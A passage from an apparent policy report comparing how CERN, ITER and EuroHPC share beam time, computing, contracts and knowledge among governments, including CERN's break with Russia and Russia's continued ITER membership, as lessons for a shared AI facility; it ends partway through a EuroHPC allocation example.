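CERN's member states pay for the laboratory in proportion to their national income, but none of them gets a share of the beam time for it. Expert committees review each proposed experiment as a whole, CERN's Research Board approves or rejects it, and the international team behind it shares the data among its members. Even the members of the Scientific Policy Committee, the laboratory's main scientific advisers, are chosen for scientific eminence "without reference to nationality", according to CERN's *Our Governance*. CERN therefore doesn't balance allocations between countries after expert review, as the ILL and the ESRF do. Governments influence CERN through the budget, the purchasing rules and the CERN Council, and they used the Council to end cooperation with Russia.

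### From a letter of intent to a beam schedule

CERN hardly needs to schedule users of its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), because the four main experiments, ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, have detectors around the ring and can all record collisions at the same time. Teams compete for beam time mostly at two older accelerators, the Proton Synchrotron (PS) and the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), which feed the LHC and also send particles to halls where experiments take turns.

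SHiP, a search for unknown particles that barely interact with ordinary matter, had to compete for a place in an underground cavern called ECN3. Slides from LIP (2022), a Portuguese physics laboratory working on SHiP, give the planned timetable. In November 2022, the expert committee for SPS experiments was to discuss letters of intent from teams interested in the cavern. In December, a task force was to report on whether CERN could deliver an intense enough beam to the cavern, whichever experiment went there, and the Research Board was to receive its first advice on the options. The board chose SHiP in March 2024. Studying the beam separately from the choice of experiment makes it harder for a team to defeat a rival's proposal by raising a technical problem that its own proposal shares.

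After CERN approves an experiment, it must still schedule the experiment's beam time. In the 2022 beam schedule, NA62, the experiment then using ECN3, had 203 days, while teams testing equipment elsewhere typically had a week or two. One of those teams, from NA60+, a planned study of colliding heavy nuclei, had seven days. CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026) recorded the Research Board's approval of the full NA60+ experiment. The schedule lists beam time by experiment rather than by country. Each team must submit a safety form at least two weeks before its slot.

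Teams from outside the member states can also ask for beam time. HERD (2023), a project with a group in China that is designing a cosmic-ray detector, planned to request four weeks for 2024: one with SPS protons, one with SPS ions and two at the PS. Such requests have to fit the machine's calendar, and the length of the ion run determines how the year is divided between proton and ion physics. According to IHEP's *2023 schedule* (2022), the SPS was due to switch from protons to lead ions for the last five weeks of the 2023 run, subject to a decision by the SPS committee.

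In the biggest collaborations, most of the competition takes place among colleagues after approval. ATLAS and CMS each had about 1,200 doctoral students in 2025, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025*, and the students in each collaboration share its recorded collisions. A group from a poor country can analyse the same data as a group from a rich one if its institute has joined the collaboration and helps build or run the detector. The collaboration decides who leads an important analysis without an outside panel ranking the candidates.

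### Pledging computers to the experiments

The LHC experiments also share computers, which is the closest match at CERN to sharing AI computing. In 2025 the experiments recorded 252 petabytes of data, up from 219 the year before, and their computers ran about 1.5 million jobs a day. These computers form the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), a network of computing centres in many countries. Except at CERN's own data centre, each country buys, runs and controls its own machines, and pledges part of their capacity to the experiments.

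Every year the four experiments estimate how much computing they will need, and a Computing Resources Scrutiny Group checks the estimates. In autumn 2023 the group had eleven members, two from CERN and nine from countries or regions with scientists in the experiments, such as Italy, the United States and the Nordic countries (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2023, *Autumn 2023 Report of the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group*). The members are independent of the experiments' management and come from the places that will pay for the computers, so they have a reason to question generous estimates.

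In spring 2023, the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group compared what each experiment had used in 2022 with what it expected to use in 2023 and had requested for 2024 (Allton, Connolly and colleagues, 2023). According to Sinervo's *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group Report* (2024), the group also meets the referees who follow computing for CERN's LHC committee. It questions each experiment in a closed session and sends its recommendations to a review board on which the funding agencies sit. In 2026 the closed sessions took place before Easter, and the board was due to meet at the end of April (WLCG, 2026).

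Comparing requests with past use is a good defence against inflated requests. An experiment that received 100 units and used 70 will struggle to justify 120 the next year. Canada's computing centres have far too many users to question each one this closely, whereas CERN's group has four applicants. That is too few for distributed peer review, but it makes scrutiny by outsiders easier.

The group has a much narrower job than an allocation panel. It takes the approved physics programme as given and works out how much computing that programme needs, so it never has to decide whether ATLAS deserves more than LHCb. A reviewer of AI workloads could do the same once someone else had decided which projects may run. Getting honest information would be harder, though, because AI companies treat the size and design of a training run as commercial secrets, whereas the LHC experiments publish their results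 and have little reason to hide their plans.

After the recommendations, the funding agencies make their pledges. For 2026, Finland pledged CMS 40,000 HS23 units of processor capacity, according to the Helsinki Institute of Physics (HIP, 2026). HS23 measures how fast a machine runs a standard set of particle physics programs, so a country can meet its pledge with whichever suitable processors are cheapest. In the United States, ALICE-USA (2026) planned to buy new processors and storage in the first quarter of the year. In the second, it would install the processors at two national laboratories and already be reviewing ALICE's needs for 2027.

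Pledged computing capacity goes to the experiment, whose members can use machines anywhere on the grid, so a country that pledges more does not get more hours for its own scientists. The Nordic countries, which make a joint pledge, receive an acknowledgement in every ALICE and ATLAS paper, according to NordForsk's *Nordic WLCG Tier-1 facility Annual report 2025*. Computing centres must accept jobs from foreign users they have never met. WLCG's *The Worldwide LHC Computing Grid input to the ESPP24-26* attributes this to a "trust framework that transcends site and national boundaries", which took two decades to build.

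Pledges are not legally binding and can fall short of what the scrutiny group recommends. When they do, the experiment has to simulate fewer collisions, keep less data on fast disks or wait longer for results. The cuts can be uneven. If an experiment needs 60 units of computing to process new data and 40 for simulations, but receives only 90, protecting the data processing means losing a quarter of the simulations.

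Experiments can also seek time on computers that nobody has pledged. In a June 2026 presentation, WLCG (2026) reports that the experiments have used supercomputers for years, mostly when spare capacity was available. Some countries may now want to pledge supercomputer time instead of ordinary clusters, which could save them money. But the same capacity may be less useful to physicists on a supercomputer, because some operators restrict access and network connections or lack the software system that the experiments rely on. The supply is also less certain when experiments must compete for a supercomputer's time. ALICE-USA's plan for 2026 included waiting to learn how much time it had won at NERSC, a US Department of Energy computing centre.

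Voluntary pledges work fairly well at CERN because a country gains little by breaking one. Its own physicists lose along with everyone else, and the computers it holds back have little strategic value. Governments would be much more tempted to break pledges to a shared AI facility. A government that kept back 10,000 promised chips could use them to train its own models while its partners waited. The partners would therefore need a way to verify deliveries and a penalty for missing them, although CERN's computing grid can do without the penalty.

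The grid also has little experience with pledges of GPUs, the chips that most AI work uses. Smirnova (2026) reported in April that no LHC experiment was ready to request or accept GPU pledges, although all plan to use a mix of processors after the current shutdown. The grid's experts are still developing a benchmark that would measure GPUs on real physics programs. Canada already counts GPU time in a common unit, so such a measure is feasible. But a chip's value depends on the software it runs, so countries pledging different chips would have to agree on which software to use to compare them.

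### Paying, voting and winning contracts

CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 member states, the latest being Slovenia, which joined in 2025. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bases their contributions on average net national income over three years. The Council revises the scale every three years and can cap what one country pays. States that join late also pay a special contribution towards equipment the others have already bought, which discourages countries from delaying membership to avoid those costs.

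Each state has one vote, however much it pays, whereas the ESRF's voting rules give weight to members' capital. Most decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, but new programmes need two thirds of all members, or 17 of the present 25. In practice the Council tries to get close to unanimity. A state loses its vote if it owes more than its contributions for the current and previous years combined, unless two thirds of the members agree that it could not help falling behind. The Convention also forbids the Director-General and staff to take instructions from any government.

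Since countries receive no beam time from CERN, their ministries can look at contracts to judge their return. CERN spent 633 million Swiss francs on purchases in 2025, according to its *Annual Procurement Report 2025*. It calculates a return coefficient much as the European Space Agency does. For supplies, CERN calls a country poorly balanced if its coefficient over four years is below 1. For long-term services on site, the threshold is 0.4.

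CERN's *Selection and Adjudication Criteria for Supply Contracts* (2025) gives firms from poorly balanced countries a second chance on contracts above 100,000 francs. Suppose a firm in France, a well-balanced country, bids lowest for a set of magnets, at 1 million francs. A Dutch firm bids 1.1 million, a Polish firm 1.18 million and a Norwegian firm 1.25 million. The Netherlands, Poland and Norway are all poorly balanced, but the Norwegian firm is excluded because its bid is more than 20 percent above the lowest. CERN first offers the contract to the Dutch firm at the French price, then to the Polish firm if the Dutch one refuses. If neither accepts, the French firm gets the contract.

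This preference costs CERN little, because it still pays the lowest price offered. The French firm, however, prepares the best bid and loses the contract to a competitor that copied its price. Good suppliers from well-balanced countries might stop bidding if this happened often, but it is rare. Unnervik (2023), in *Proposed revisions of the Procurement Rules*, counted between two and eight cases a year from 2018 to 2022, about 2.5 percent of tenders and price enquiries.

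For some purchases CERN goes further and invites only firms from countries with especially low returns. Unnervik called this a powerful tool but warned that it could reduce competition and raise prices. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* lists twelve countries whose firms qualify in the year to February 2027. It also shows that 18 of the 25 full members are poorly balanced for supplies, including Germany and the United Kingdom, while the two host countries, France and Switzerland, are well balanced.

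In practice, CERN has aimed to keep no more than three countries below a return in contracts of 0.4, half the minimum that the European Space Agency guarantees. It met this target in 2025, when only Norway and Israel were below 0.4. Most members thus accept a return that would cause a dispute at the space agency, perhaps because they joined CERN mainly for the physics.

### Civilian research and its limits

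The Convention also requires that CERN have "no concern with work for military requirements" and that its results be "published or otherwise made generally available". These clauses make it easier for rival states to work together, because none of them can expect to gain a weapon or a secret. They would be harder to apply to advanced AI, where publication could give anyone access to a dangerous model. This is one of the problems that planners of a "CERN for AI" have to solve.

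The clauses cover only CERN's own activities. A partner institute can do military research at home without breaching them, and a member state need not share information it considers sensitive for its security. These limits mattered little in most years, but the one on partner institutes became a serious problem when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

### The break with Russia and Belarus

Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member state, so it had no vote on the Council's decisions. At an extraordinary meeting on 8 March 2022, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. By the end of the month it had ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions, according to CERN Courier's *Council decides new measures for Russia and Belarus* (2022). In June it announced that CERN's agreements with Russia and Belarus would lapse in 2024, but kept the decision under review. Research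 Professional News quoted a statement that the decision condemned the invasion while leaving "the door ajar" for scientific collaboration.

The agreements with Russia and Belarus would have renewed automatically for five years unless either side gave six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The Council therefore had to take a further decision to end them. It did so on 15 December 2023 (Meduza, *Concerning CERN*, 2024), 12 days before the notice deadline for Belarus. Cooperation with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

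The Council excluded institutions rather than nationalities, so Russian and Belarusian scientists could stay if they had another employer. About 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia worked at CERN before the invasion, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). That figure includes several hundred from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna, which has its own agreement with CERN. Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* put the number affected by the 2024 cut-off at over 400.

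About 90 scientists, roughly a fifth of those affected, found posts in Europe or the United States and could remain. CERN gave priority to people who were essential to the accelerator or experiments and to those who would be in danger if they returned, some of whom had signed statements against the Russian government. Around 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

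The remaining partners also had to replace Russia's money and equipment. Joachim Mnich, then CERN's director for research and computing, told Physics Today that Russia had been due to pay 2.3 million francs a year towards running the experiments. It had also promised equipment worth 50 million francs for upgrades. Losing the equipment was the larger problem, because a missing detector part can delay everyone, and another institute may need years to learn how to make it. Mnich thought colleagues had acquired the necessary knowledge in most cases, but that science might suffer in some.

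The Council's delegates, who represented member states, gave the war as their reason for ending cooperation with Russia. No expert committee had found fault with the Russian teams' physics. Scientists made one related decision themselves in spring 2023, when the experiments stopped naming Russian institutes in the author lists of their papers.

### The exception for Dubna

JINR was a harder case because it is formally an international organisation, with 16 member countries, mostly in eastern Europe and Asia. CERN has worked with it since 1957. In March 2022 the Council suspended JINR's observer status and endorsed the management's decision to suspend exchanges of money, materials and staff (CERN, 2022). The Council did not end the agreement itself, which was to expire in January 2025.

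The Council considered ending the agreement in June 2024. According to Swissinfo, the motion needed a two-thirds majority and failed because many countries abstained, although only Hungary clearly opposed it. Hungary could not have blocked the motion alone, so the abstentions must have counted against it, as they do when a rule requires two thirds of all members rather than of those voting. CERN (2024) records only that the Council decided not to terminate the agreement. If the usual five-year terms apply, it now runs until January 2030.

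Gianotti, then Director-General, confirmed that JINR would keep taking part but that the restrictions from March 2022 would remain. Existing projects can carry on, but CERN and JINR can't start new ones together. Only scientists already involved can participate, so new students can't join. A CERN spokesperson told Swissinfo that the relationship was symbolic, but it still matters to the scientists who keep their access.

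Critics think JINR's international status is mostly a formality. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, told Physics Today that nearly 80 percent of JINR's budget and 93 percent of its employees come from Russia. JINR also works with at least 78 Russian institutes that are under Western or Japanese sanctions for helping to supply the military. Vladimir Putin visited JINR for a meeting on defence and security on 13 June 2024, days before the Council's decision. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's delegate to the Council, argues that some of the research in Dubna has military as well as civilian uses.

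People can accept all of this and still support continued contact. Hannes Jung, a physicist on CMS and co-founder of the Science4Peace Forum, thinks the agreement with JINR is worth keeping as a channel for contact, and that cutting ties departs from CERN's history of cooperation across borders. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who grew up in Dubna, worries that young Russians who can no longer come to CERN may go to China or use their skills in ways that help the Russian military. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors, answers that this is "a hot war" and that cooperation can resume when it ends.

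The two sides disagree mainly about what exclusion achieves. If research at CERN gives Russian institutes skills or prestige that they use for the war, excluding them has some value even if it changes no government's mind. If those institutes would do the same military work anyway, exclusion mostly harms physicists. Nobody in the debate has offered a good way to measure either effect. JINR's military links are better documented than the claim that its work at CERN contributes to them. Glazov's fear that excluded students will turn to weapons work is as speculative as that claim.

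The Council has since moved closer to Ukraine without reopening the JINR decision. In December 2025 it agreed to join an international coalition supporting Ukrainian science, according to CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025). In spring 2026 the computing grid's managers had no news about their network connections with Russia and were operating as before, perhaps because JINR still takes part. European governments have not applied the same rule to every shared machine. Russia remains a partner in the fusion project ITER, as Euronews' *The Russian exception* (2026) reported in September.

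## ITER: contributions in kind and experiments still to come

ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France, has not allocated any experimental time because it has never run. According to ANS's *ITER begins operations at its magnet cold test facility*, research operation should begin in 2034. The machine should reach full magnetic energy in 2036 and start using deuterium and tritium, the fuel for producing large amounts of fusion power, in 2039. ITER already offers a lot of evidence about how rival governments can divide the cost, work and knowledge of a single machine, but it will offer none about ranking experiments until it runs.

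### Paying with parts

ITER has seven members: China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the atomic energy community through which European countries take part. They signed the ITER Agreement in November 2006, and the Official Journal of the European Union published its text as *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006). The cost shares and draft voting rules below come from the negotiators' final report, reproduced in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006).

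| Member | Share of construction | Share of operation | Votes during construction | Votes during operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom | 45.46% | 34% | 3 | 6 |
| Japan | 9.09% | 13% | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 9.09% | 13% | 1 | 3 |
| China, India, Korea, Russia (each) | 9.09% | 10% | 1 | 2 |

Europe pays the most because it hosts the machine. Japan also wanted to host it, and the dispute blocked the project until June 2005. To settle the dispute, Europe gave Japan manufacturing work worth about 10 percent of the construction cost, promised to support a Japanese director-general and accepted extra Japanese staff. Each side also agreed to put 339 million euros into joint fusion research in Japan. Governments would probably fight even harder over the site of a shared AI facility, since the host could seize the chips.

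Members provide more than 80 percent of the construction resources in kind, mostly as finished components. The negotiators divided these into about 90 packages and gave each a value in a unit called the kIUA, equal to one million US dollars at January 1989 prices. The construction total is 3,578 kIUA, of which each member except Europe owes 325.

A member gets credit for the agreed value of a component, whatever it spends. The central solenoid, the magnet in the middle of the machine, counts for 39.6 kIUA of the American contribution. The United States keeps the saving if its factories build the magnet cheaply and bears the loss if the cost doubles. Members therefore don't have to audit one another's accounts, which would be difficult because, as ITER points out, manufacturing costs vary widely between countries. But the fixed values are a poor guide to the machine's actual cost.

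The gap between credit and cost appeared early. In 2005 the US Department of Energy raised its estimate for the American share from $513 million to $924 million, according to *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005). The new figure included $101 million for a project office and $132 million for contingencies. Without those, the estimate was still 35 percent higher than the original.

### Interfaces and delay

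Several members often share the work on a single component. Six members supply the superconducting cable for the toroidal field magnets, which surround the plasma. Europe and Japan wind the cable into coils, and Japan makes nearly all of the steel structures that hold them. For the vacuum vessel, the negotiators gave 80 percent of the main chamber to Europe and 20 percent to Korea, the shielding to India, and the ports to Korea and Russia.

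In-kind contributions bring advanced manufacturing to each member's own industry, though a single buyer would be unlikely to choose this arrangement. It is a form of fair return in which members gain know-how. The Russian state media outlet 俄罗斯卫星通讯社 describes the creation of a domestic superconductor industry as Russia's greatest benefit from ITER (*俄库尔恰托夫研究所所长：俄方代表将在ITER管理机构中担任多职位*, 2026).

The central ITER Organization has to make all these parts fit together, but it holds few of the contracts. Each member's domestic agency hires the manufacturers, while ITER's staff write the specifications and monitor the work. If an agency cannot deliver a part, it must agree on a recovery plan with the director-general or pay for ITER to obtain it. Even with that payment, the project can lose years if few factories know how to make the part.

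ITER's start date has slipped repeatedly. The table draws on CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*, Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER remains on track*, Physics Today's *ITER costs are pinned down with caveats* and the current schedule.

| Schedule set in | Expected start | Start with deuterium and tritium |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | – |
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | December 2025 at the earliest | – |
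| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

Between 2006 and 2024, ITER's expected start moved back by 18 years, so it was still ten years away. The last delay is partly due to a change in what counts as the start. The earlier dates were for a brief low-power test, which ITER has dropped in favour of starting later with a more complete machine. Nuclear Engineering International reports that running the test in 2025 would have meant using a machine with known defects inside. External reviewers had warned that the 2016 schedule left no margin for problems.

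It is hard to say how much of the delay comes from dividing the work. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June* attributes the latest delay to the pandemic, faulty joints on the vacuum vessel and cracked cooling pipes. The joints connect separately built sections, so dividing the manufacturing may have made that fault more likely or harder to correct. The pipes are weaker evidence that division caused delay, because they belong to the thermal shield, which the negotiators had assigned entirely to Korea. ITER is also the first machine of its kind, so there is no single-owner version to compare it with.

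Europe's costs have grown along with the delays. Research Professional News' *Iter to cost Europe 10bn* (2017) reports that Europe's part was estimated at 2.7 billion euros in 2001 and capped at 6.6 billion in 2010. Feore's *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (2026) reports that by October 2025 the European Court of Auditors put the European contribution at 25.8 billion. These figures cover different periods and price levels, so they exaggerate the real growth, but the increase is still very large.

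Recent progress has been better. ITER (2025) reported that the project was slightly ahead of schedule and under budget in 2024 and 2025. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the vacuum vessel's nine sector modules almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Partners can evidently assemble a machine from parts made on three continents once they have set a realistic schedule, although a new schedule is easier to meet in its first two years than later on.

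### Equal knowledge and separate vetoes

All members share equally in the knowledge, although they bear different shares of the cost. A member that develops an invention for ITER must license it free of charge to all the others for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them licences for commercial fusion, on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. Know-how that a company had before joining the project is better protected, because the company's government need only make its best efforts to license it for commercial use or to make the component that uses it available on reasonable terms.

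Russia can therefore pay a tenth of the running costs and receive all of the scientific results. The other members lose little by this, because results, unlike beam time, don't run out when more people use them. The same is true of a trained AI model, so partners in a joint AI project could each receive a full copy. They would have to trust one another much more than ITER's members do, because an army or a company could use a powerful model immediately, while commercial fusion is still far off.

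Members must use whatever they receive or generate under the Agreement only for peaceful purposes, and may not pass it to others for weapons. The Agreement does not require them to transfer technology in breach of their own export controls. No inspectorate enforces the peaceful-use rule, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if the parties agree.

Every member sits on ITER's Council, which must be unanimous to change the total budget or cost shares, choose a director-general, or admit a new member. On most other matters it seeks consensus and can vote if that fails. Under the draft rules, a decision during construction needs six of the nine votes. During operation it needs 11 of 20 votes, from at least four members, so Europe, Japan and the United States could not pass a decision on their own. The Council can approve the yearly programme without unanimity, so members could outvote a partner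 over which experiments to run.

Since 2017, any member except Europe has been free to withdraw, and none has done so. Leaving wouldn't save a member much at this stage, because it would still owe its full contribution to construction. The other members could also go on using its inventions, because the licences it has granted them would remain in force.

The Agreement's expiry may be a bigger problem. The Agreement runs for 35 years from 2007, with about the last five reserved for shutting the machine down, so experiments would end around 2037, two years before the deuterium-tritium phase begins. The Council can extend the Agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously by 2036, which gives every member a veto over the experiments ITER was meant to carry out.

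Even the full extension of the ITER agreement looks too short for the planned research. *The 2024 New Baseline ITER Research Plan* (Yoon, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) allows five 16-month campaigns for the first deuterium-tritium phase, which would last until at least 2045. If the members again reserved five years for shutdown, they would have to stop experiments in about 2047, early in the second phase. To run longer, all seven members would have to ratify an amendment.

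### How ITER and JET choose experiments

The negotiators wanted a common research programme instead of blocks of time for each country. They agreed that every member should be able to take part "in accordance with its relative contributions", with remote access to the data, but did not translate this into hours. It isn't clear which contributions count. Europe could claim 45 percent based on construction or 34 percent based on operation.

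Planning so far has not followed the cost shares. According to ITER, each member nominated five experts for the new research plan, preferably younger people who may still be working when the experiments begin. China therefore had as many nominees as Europe. Greenfield and Collins (2022), in *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop*, propose a similar approach during operation, with international working groups for each scientific topic. American scientists would compete for US funding through peer review, so part of the selection on merit would take place within the US. This plan comes from the US fusion community, and the other members have not necessarily accepted it.

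The machine limits how freely members could divide the time. Yoon and colleagues set aside 27 months for the first research phase, which starts with hydrogen at low currents, moves to deuterium and then returns to hydrogen at full current. The deuterium work must finish about a year before people enter the vessel, so that the vessel's radioactivity can decay. The first deuterium-tritium phase also has a neutron budget of about 1 percent of the machine's lifetime total. Because each experiment uses up some of the radiation the machine can tolerate as well as time, a country could not use its tenth of the schedule however it chose.

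The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion machine in England that closed in December 2023, offers a precedent. In its last years, EUROfusion, the consortium of European fusion laboratories, ran JET in one programme with several smaller machines. *Overview of the EUROfusion Tokamak Exploitation programme in support of ITER* (2024) reports that researchers first tested plasma control methods on the smaller machines, which helped them set up experiments on JET.

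EUROfusion chooses experiments before it chooses people. It asks for proposals, groups the work into research topics, and then invites scientists to join those topics. In the rounds after JET closed, applicants wrote two or three sentences for each topic and machine, explaining what they would contribute and which physics question their contribution would address. Successful applicants join a shared team, whereas astronomers win private telescope hours. An AI facility could borrow the staged approach by requiring a small trial before a large training run. Shared teams would be harder to copy where the applicants are competing companies.

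### Why Russia is still a member

Russia has remained in ITER since invading Ukraine in 2022, although the EU has excluded it from its main research programmes and CERN has ended cooperation with Russian institutes. Russia's relations with ITER have even expanded. *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare* (Andersen, 2026) reports that ITER signed an agreement with Russia's Kurchatov Institute in June 2026 on research, training and information exchange. Russia's science minister, Valery Falkov, visited the site in July.

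The treaty largely explains this. It has no clause for expelling or suspending a member, and adding one would need Russia's own consent. Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea all imposed sanctions on Russia after the invasion, and under the draft rules they together have exactly the six votes needed for an ordinary decision. That is enough to outvote Russia on a yearly budget, but not to remove it. Even a clause allowing expulsion by a unanimous vote of the other members might not have helped, because China and India did not join the sanctions.

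Dependence on Russian parts is the second explanation. Alain Bécoulet, a senior ITER manager, said at a congress in St Petersburg in December 2026 that the project could not develop without Russia, according to Век's *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026). He had good reason to be polite, since he was waiting for deliveries and speaking to a Russian news agency at a Russian event. But the dependence is real. The 2006 division assigned packages worth 102 kIUA, almost a third of Russia's construction contribution, to Russia alone. The largest covers switching equipment for the magnets' power supply. Russia is the only supplier of these packages under the agreement, though other countries may be able to make the equipment.

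Contributing parts instead of money also avoids some of the difficulty of dealing with a country under sanctions. Falkov says that 90 percent of Russia's contribution is investment by its own companies and research teams (Мулько, 2026, *Фальков отметил объединительную роль проекта ИТЭР в отношениях между странами*). Most of the spending therefore stays in Russia, and the other members receive equipment without sending money there.

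Russia may still have a place in ITER because the EU is more lenient about anything nuclear. The EU has never imposed sanctions on Russia's nuclear sector (Mukhina, 2026). If that leniency is the main reason, the project's design matters less to Russia's place than ITER's supporters think. The policy may not last, since several members of the European Parliament have asked whether the EU plans to phase out its dependence on Russian participation.

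All these explanations predict that Russia would stay, so its continued membership can't show which matters most. The coming years should be more informative. If the other members' dependence on Russian parts protects Russia, pressure to push it out should grow as its last components arrive. If the treaty protects it, little will change before the vote on extending the Agreement, which will require Russia's consent even if the other members no longer need its equipment.

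ITER's record supports only the limited claim that interdependence can hold a project together when no member can finish alone and none can easily remove another. Interdependence did not deter Russia from going to war, and it gave Russia some power over a machine to which Europe contributes far more than any other member. Partners in an AI facility could also make themselves interdependent by each supplying something essential, but a data centre takes much less time to build than ITER. Once it was running, their interdependence would weaken quickly unless they still needed one another for replacement chips or repairs.

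## EuroHPC supercomputers: access time in proportion to money

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments. By law, the EU receives computing time in proportion to what it pays, and the governments receive the rest. ITER's members, by contrast, have never worked out how many experimental hours their contributions will entitle them to.

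EuroHPC dates from 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. Its Governing Board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to Ducznal's *The EuroHPC Supercomputing Infrastructure*. EuroHPC's machines resemble a shared AI facility more closely than any telescope or accelerator does. The computers operating in January 2026 had 30,324 GPUs, with another 27,104 due soon (Axner 2026).

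EuroHPC's review procedure predates its supercomputers. From 2010, the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE) ran a common competition for time on supercomputers in several countries. Its 22nd call, which closed in October 2020, led to 43 awards totalling 1.9 billion core hours, according to insideHPC's *PRACE 22nd Call for Proposals Results in 43 Awards* (2021). A core hour is one processor core running for one hour. PRACE also ran the reviews for EuroHPC's first computers until EuroHPC took over at the end of 2022, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*.

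### Dividing the hours by cost

*Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021) lets the EU pay up to half the cost of buying and running the largest EuroHPC supercomputers. The EU's share of the access time is "directly proportional" to its payment, so it can't exceed 50 percent. On mid-range machines the limit is 35 percent. The host country, or the group of countries that shares the cost with it, gets the remaining time. Later amendments include Regulation 2026/150 on AI gigafactories.

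According to Axner's figures, the EU has paid close to the maximum toward purchase costs. A petascale machine performs at least a million billion operations per second, and an exascale machine a thousand times as many.

| Group of machines | Purchase cost | EU contribution | EU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petascale and pre-exascale | €510.0 million | €240.0 million | 47% |
| Exascale | €567.8 million | €283.9 million | 50% |
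| Mid-range machines and upgrades | €153.1 million | €53.6 million | 35% |

Suppose a mid-range supercomputer offers 10 million node hours a year, where a node is one of the servers that make up the machine. The EU pays 35 percent of the cost, the host country 50 percent and a neighbour 15 percent. The EU gets 3.5 million node hours, and the host and its neighbour share the other 6.5 million. A strictly proportional split would give the host 5 million and the neighbour 1.5 million, but the Regulation lets them agree on a different one. If another country joins later, its hours come out of the 6.5 million, because new partners can't reduce the EU's share.

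EuroHPC divides computing hours between the EU and national governments before anyone applies for them, so it doesn't need the national corrections that the ILL and the ESRF make after expert review. The EU's share goes to a single European competition without national quotas, rather like Webb's. Each government awards its own share as it likes, much as Gemini's partners rank their own astronomers. Scientists can apply for both. Researchers in a participating state that paid for none of the machines can still compete for the EU's hours.

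Even a small stake can be worth having. *EuroHPC JU systems access policies and procedures* (Axner, 2021) put Sweden's share of LUMI, a very large computer in Finland, at 3.5 percent. That was about 20 petaflops, more than all of Dardel, a supercomputer in Sweden.

Bulgaria paid for 65 percent of Discoverer, a petascale machine in Sofia, through a consortium called PetaSC. PetaSC's *Access Policy of the Discoverer supercomputer* (2024) reserves Bulgaria's share of the computing time for national calls and for joint projects with partners in the Balkans, the Middle East and elsewhere. Independent experts score most proposals, but PetaSC's business development manager chairs the panel that allocates the hours, and PetaSC's chairman can also grant discretionary time. The EU has no say in most of these decisions because it paid for only the other 35 percent of the machine.

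Hosting is attractive enough that the Regulation limits how often a country can do it. A country that has won one of the larger computers must wait at least five years before competing to host the next generation. This spreads the machines across Europe, but it may also prevent the best-qualified site from competing.

### From application to award

Applicants for the EU's share must be based in a member state or in a country associated with the relevant EU research programme, though the Board can make exceptions. Small requests for testing or developing software need only pass a technical feasibility check. In 2026, applicants who wanted to run performance tests could expect an answer within three weeks, according to IT4Innovations' *How to access European supercomputers in 2026*.

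Projects that need a lot of computing time apply through two larger competitions, Regular Access and Extreme Scale Access. *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers*, a late-2025 overview by the Czech computing centre IT4Innovations, gives review times of four months for Regular Access and six for Extreme Scale Access. Both normally provide time for a year.

*Calls for Access & Peer-Review* (Meštrović, 2023) describes the steps an Extreme Scale request goes through. Staff check the paperwork, and technical reviewers assess whether the software can run well on the chosen machine. Scientific reviewers then evaluate the project, and the applicants can respond. Rapporteurs, experts assigned to particular proposals, write reports for a meeting of the Access Resource Committee, a body of scientists and engineers. A resource allocation panel then uses the committee's ranking to allocate hours on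 particular machines, and the Governing Board adopts the resulting list.

In 2023, Regular Access used panels for each scientific field and then a "super panel" to combine their results. In its 2025 call, EuroHPC simplified this process by assigning the ranking to the Access Resource Committee and cut the number of deadlines from three a year to two (EuroHPC JU, 2025).

Reviewers give up to 5 points each for excellence, for innovation and impact, and for the quality and efficiency of the plan. A proposal needs at least 3 on every criterion and at least 10 in total. EuroHPC also runs separate tracks, and in 2023 it reserved 75 percent of the time for academic applicants, 20 percent for industry and 5 percent for the public sector. A company could therefore win time with a score that would have been too low in the academic track.

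PetaSC adapted much of its policy from EuroHPC's, and the policy gives its resource allocation panel considerable discretion. The panel starts from the experts' ranking but may reduce a request, and must consider how to get the most out of the machine. It may also award slightly more time than the computer has, presumably because some projects won't use all of theirs. Rejected applicants can appeal. A facility could discreetly favour certain projects by having its panel cut their requests less than others.

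### A worked allocation

Meštrović illustrates the last steps with an example in which a machine has 80 million core hours available and five requests total 200 million.

| Rank | Grade out of 15 | Core hours requested | Core hours awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2 | 14 | 60 million | 60 million |
| 3 | 10 | 70 million | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 10 million | 0 |
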